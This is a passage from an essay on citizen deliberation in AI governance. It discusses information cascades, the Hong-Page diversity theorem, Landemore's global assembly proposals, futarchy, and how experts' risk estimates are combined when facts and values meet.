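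A cascade is more clearly harmful. Imagine people who state their opinions one after another, each with private evidence that is right with probability 0.6. The first two follow their own evidence. If they agree, everyone after them should go along, even against their own evidence, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The first two are both right with probability 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.16. If they disagree, their opinions cancel and the process starts again. So the group ends up right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, even if a hundred people speak. If 101 people with equally good private evidence had voted without hearing one another's opinions, the majority would have been right with probability 0.979. A group can avoid a cascade by having everyone write down an opinion before anyone speaks.

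Splitting people into small rooms also limits the damage from shared errors, because the rooms can err independently of one another even if everyone within a room votes alike. But participants in a deliberative poll all read the same briefing and hear the same experts, so a mistake in what they read or hear reaches every room.

### When nobody knows whose view will matter

Landemore offers a different argument for inclusive groups in her book *Democratic Reason* (2013). If we knew what knowledge a decision required, we could appoint the people who had it. When the question is uncertain, we don't know this, so she thinks it is safest to include everyone, or a random sample if there are too many people to talk together. One of her examples is the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum knows how people handle a switchblade, knowledge that nobody choosing a jury would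 have thought to look for.

She draws on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Let $X$ be a finite set of possible solutions to a problem, and let $V(x)$ be the value of solution $x$, with a single best solution $x^*$. Each person starts from some solution, improves it as far as they can and stops. If $\phi(x)$ is where a person who starts at $x$ stops, then

$$V(\phi(x)) \ge V(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(\phi(x)) = \phi(x).$$

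In words, people never make a solution worse, and they can't improve on the point where they got stuck. The theorem also assumes that:

- nobody reaches $x^*$ from every starting point;
- for every solution except $x^*$, at least one kind of person can improve on it;
- one kind of person has the best average performance, with no ties.

In Hong and Page's model, members of a group take turns working on a problem, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result. Hong and Page conclude that if we draw people at random from a population containing every kind, then with probability 1 there are numbers $N_1$ and $N$, with $N$ larger, such that a group of $N_1$ random people outperforms the $N_1$ people who do best individually out of $N$.

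For example, suppose there are four AI policies, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. An engineer can get from the first or second policy to the best one, but sees no way to improve the third. A nurse can get from the third to the best, but can't improve the first or second. If all four starting points are equally likely, the engineer averages 3.75 and the nurse 2.75. Ten engineers also average 3.75, because they all get stuck in the same place. A group with one engineer and one nurse always reaches 4.

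The example also shows why Landemore wants large groups. If one person in a thousand has the nurse's insight, the chance that a random assembly includes such a person is about 14 percent with 150 members and about 63 percent with 1,000. An open invitation to submit evidence might find such a person more cheaply.

### Does diversity beat ability?

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that Hong and Page's theorem is trivial, because its assumptions almost contain its conclusion. A large enough random group includes every kind of person, so somebody can always improve on an imperfect solution, while the best people out of a large enough pool are all copies of the same person, who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also pointed out that the theorem needs an extra assumption about $V$, and argued that randomness, rather than diversity, explained the results of the computer simulations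 published with it.

Defenders can accept that the proof is simple, since simple results can be important. In 2019, Daniel Singer answered the point about randomness by arguing that the variety of methods in the random groups explains their success. But in the same year, Singer, Patrick Grim and others found that the result depends on the kind of problem. Hong and Page's simulations gave each solution a random value, so skill at one problem helped little with the next. On less random problems, where skill carries over, groups of the best performers could do better than random groups.

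A more serious difficulty for the referendum is that everyone in the model agrees on $V$ and recognises an improvement on sight. If the nurse proposed the best policy and the engineers mistakenly thought it was worth 2, the group would stay where it is. People arguing over advanced AI can't check which policy is safer, and they disagree about how much safety is worth. The theorem is also about finding solutions, not voting on them. It gives some support to asking a diverse group which kinds of licence or ban belong on the ballot, but much less to trusting that group's choice between them.

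### Landemore's plans for AI

Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026) proposes a worldwide deliberation in three tiers. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do and what it must never do. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, so the world would have at least a draft if time ran out. Next, people would discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. Last, local and national citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

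Landemore thinks the quickest tier is feasible because companies have already tried parts of it. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. She also admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity, that the models' values are often more extreme than those of the people they would summarize, and that outsiders may be unable to tell how a model turned the answers into a draft.

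Adding respondents doesn't correct a bias in the summary. Suppose 52 percent of people want to forbid a system, and the model misreads one in twenty of their answers as support. The reported share opposed is 49.4 percent, whether a thousand people answered or a billion. Public oversight might catch this, but Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

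A small version of the second tier already exists. In 2024, Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what to do about fraudulent deepfake advertisements, then selected 447 people to discuss the question at tables of ten. Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, says the AI only facilitated, and that people had to convince the other nine at their table before an idea could go further. One person's unusual knowledge can spread this way, but only if the others can recognise its value.

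Courts could not enforce the final constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which campaigners can hold them to. That comparison is more encouraging for a norm that can build up over decades than for a decision due within a year or two.

The following month, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compared the race between companies and between governments to a stag hunt. If the hunters all keep their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a hare, the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter chases it only for fear that someone else will. Landemore and Tang conclude that the racers need assurance more than force. They argue that evaluators brought in by the companies can't reassure a rival government, so they call for a citizens' assembly that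 represents humanity and is independent of both companies and states.

To see how much assurance the racers would need, suppose a share of the stag is worth 10 and a hare is worth 4. With one rival, a hunter should stay if the rival is more than 40 percent likely to stay. With five rivals who decide independently, each must be at least 83 percent likely to stay. Inspectors could raise the racers' confidence in one another, and an assembly might make the inspectors' reports more credible, though its members couldn't inspect a data centre themselves.

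The argument also assumes that everyone prefers a shared slowdown to winning. A government that values a lead at 12 would run even if it fully trusted its rivals. Whether a lead is worth that much depends largely on how dangerous the technology is, which is the fact in dispute.

### What a random assembly leaves out

Critics of sortition, the random selection of citizens, think its supporters want democracy without politics. In their view, people form opinions as members of unions, churches, parties and movements, and these groups last long enough to bargain, lose and try again. Losers accept defeat partly because they expect another chance. An assembly of strangers dissolves after a few weekends, so no group remains to defend its compromise.

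Landemore cites France's Citizens' Convention on Climate as proof that citizens' assemblies work, while critics call President Macron's experiments with assemblies a failure because they did not relieve public discontent. Both could be right, since an assembly can produce thoughtful proposals that no powerful group feels bound to support.

The critics prefer cases like the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, which David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code*. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families won a place in it, and after ten years most of those involved could accept the result. Their stake in the outcome gave them knowledge and a reason to keep going.

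But organised interests are not always representative. In a debate on AI, developers would be among the best organised, while people whose jobs might disappear in five years may not yet know that they have anything in common. Random selection gives these people seats even if they haven't organised. And if a durable compromise takes as long as the critics say, AI may develop too quickly for one to be reached in time.

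### Aims for citizens, means for experts

Citizens may not need to judge the technical facts at all. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose society's aims, while politicians and experts work out how to achieve them. Passengers can choose a ship's destination without knowing how to navigate. Citizens keep control as long as the experts sincerely pursue the chosen aims. Competing experts and politicians can expose those who don't.

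*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) divides the work in more detail. An assembly would state what society values and how much risk it accepts, and would later review whether institutions had respected those limits. It would not diagnose technical incidents, because that requires speed, specialized knowledge and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, officials would act within limits the assembly had helped set beforehand.

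This fits what the deliberative polls found. People who remain unsure how a model learns can still sensibly say that an agent should ask before spending their money. The review would be harder, because an assembly that can't diagnose an incident must rely on someone else's account of it. If officials say they shut a system down because it was copying itself, the assembly can judge whether copying would justify a shutdown, but it needs independent investigators to establish that the copying happened.

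### Betting on the facts

The economist Robin Hanson would leave the factual part to prediction markets instead of officials. He calls the system futarchy, with the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters and their representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Traders would then bet on what welfare will be if the country adopts a policy and, separately, if it doesn't. The country would adopt the policy if market prices implied higher welfare with it than without it, and bets on the option not chosen would be refunded.

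Markets have some advantages over an exam for voters. People who know more can bet more, people who know nothing have a reason to stay out, and nobody has to certify the experts. A company could try to push the price toward the result it wants, but Hanson argues that this creates profits for anyone who bets against it. In laboratory markets that he ran with colleagues, manipulators did not make prices less accurate.

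Transformative AI would be a hard case for the system. Suppose welfare will be 60 if the country forbids the technology. If the country permits it, there is an 80 percent chance that welfare will be 70 and a 20 percent chance that a disaster will kill everyone and reduce welfare to 0. Expected welfare under permission is 56, so the country should forbid the technology. But traders who bet on disaster can't collect their winnings if it happens. If traders ignore that possibility, they will price permission at 70, and market prices will favor permitting the technology.

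The market could instead forecast a measurable near-term outcome, such as how many systems will escape their developers' control within two years. That helps only if small failures come before large ones.

A price can also be misleading when there is no disaster. If traders expect the government to permit the system only after excellent results in secret tests, they will predict high welfare under permission because of those results, and the price won't measure the effect of permission itself.

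### Do the facts and values come apart?

This division of work requires that citizens can state their values without settling the facts, and that experts can report the facts without adding their own values. Suppose an assembly decides that the country should permit a system if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 percent. Five experts estimate the chance at 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 10 percent. The country would permit the system if it used their median, 0.2 percent, but forbid it if it used their average, about 2.2 percent. Although the assembly stated its aim precisely and the experts answered honestly, whoever chooses how to combine the estimates makes the decision.

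Using the median largely ignores a lone pessimistic expert, while using the average lets that expert block the system. The choice between them isn't purely technical, because it depends partly on the expert's record and partly on how much worse a catastrophe would be than a needless ban.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made a more general version of this point in 1953. He argued that scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a conclusion, and that this decision should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. His reply works well for weather forecasts, where forecasters' records show how reliable their probabilities are, but less well when experts differ by a factor of a hundred and nobody has a record.

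Besides choosing a threshold, an assembly could deal with part of the problem by deciding how to combine conflicting estimates and whether developers must show that a system is safe or opponents must show that it is dangerous. Making these decisions before seeing the estimates would prevent its members from picking the rules that favoured their own side. Experts would then publish all their estimates and reasons instead of a single verdict.

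Irreversibility creates a problem that no rule chosen in advance can remove, because people often learn what they want by living with what they chose. Citizens might aim for cheap medicine and higher incomes, get both, and find after five years that they mind depending on machines more than they expected. With an ordinary policy, they could revise their aims and tell the experts to change course, but they can't do that if the country can no longer withdraw the technology. Citizens therefore have good reason to decide how fast to proceed and whether to keep a way back, even though these may look like technical questions about means, because the answers determine whether they can ever choose different aims.
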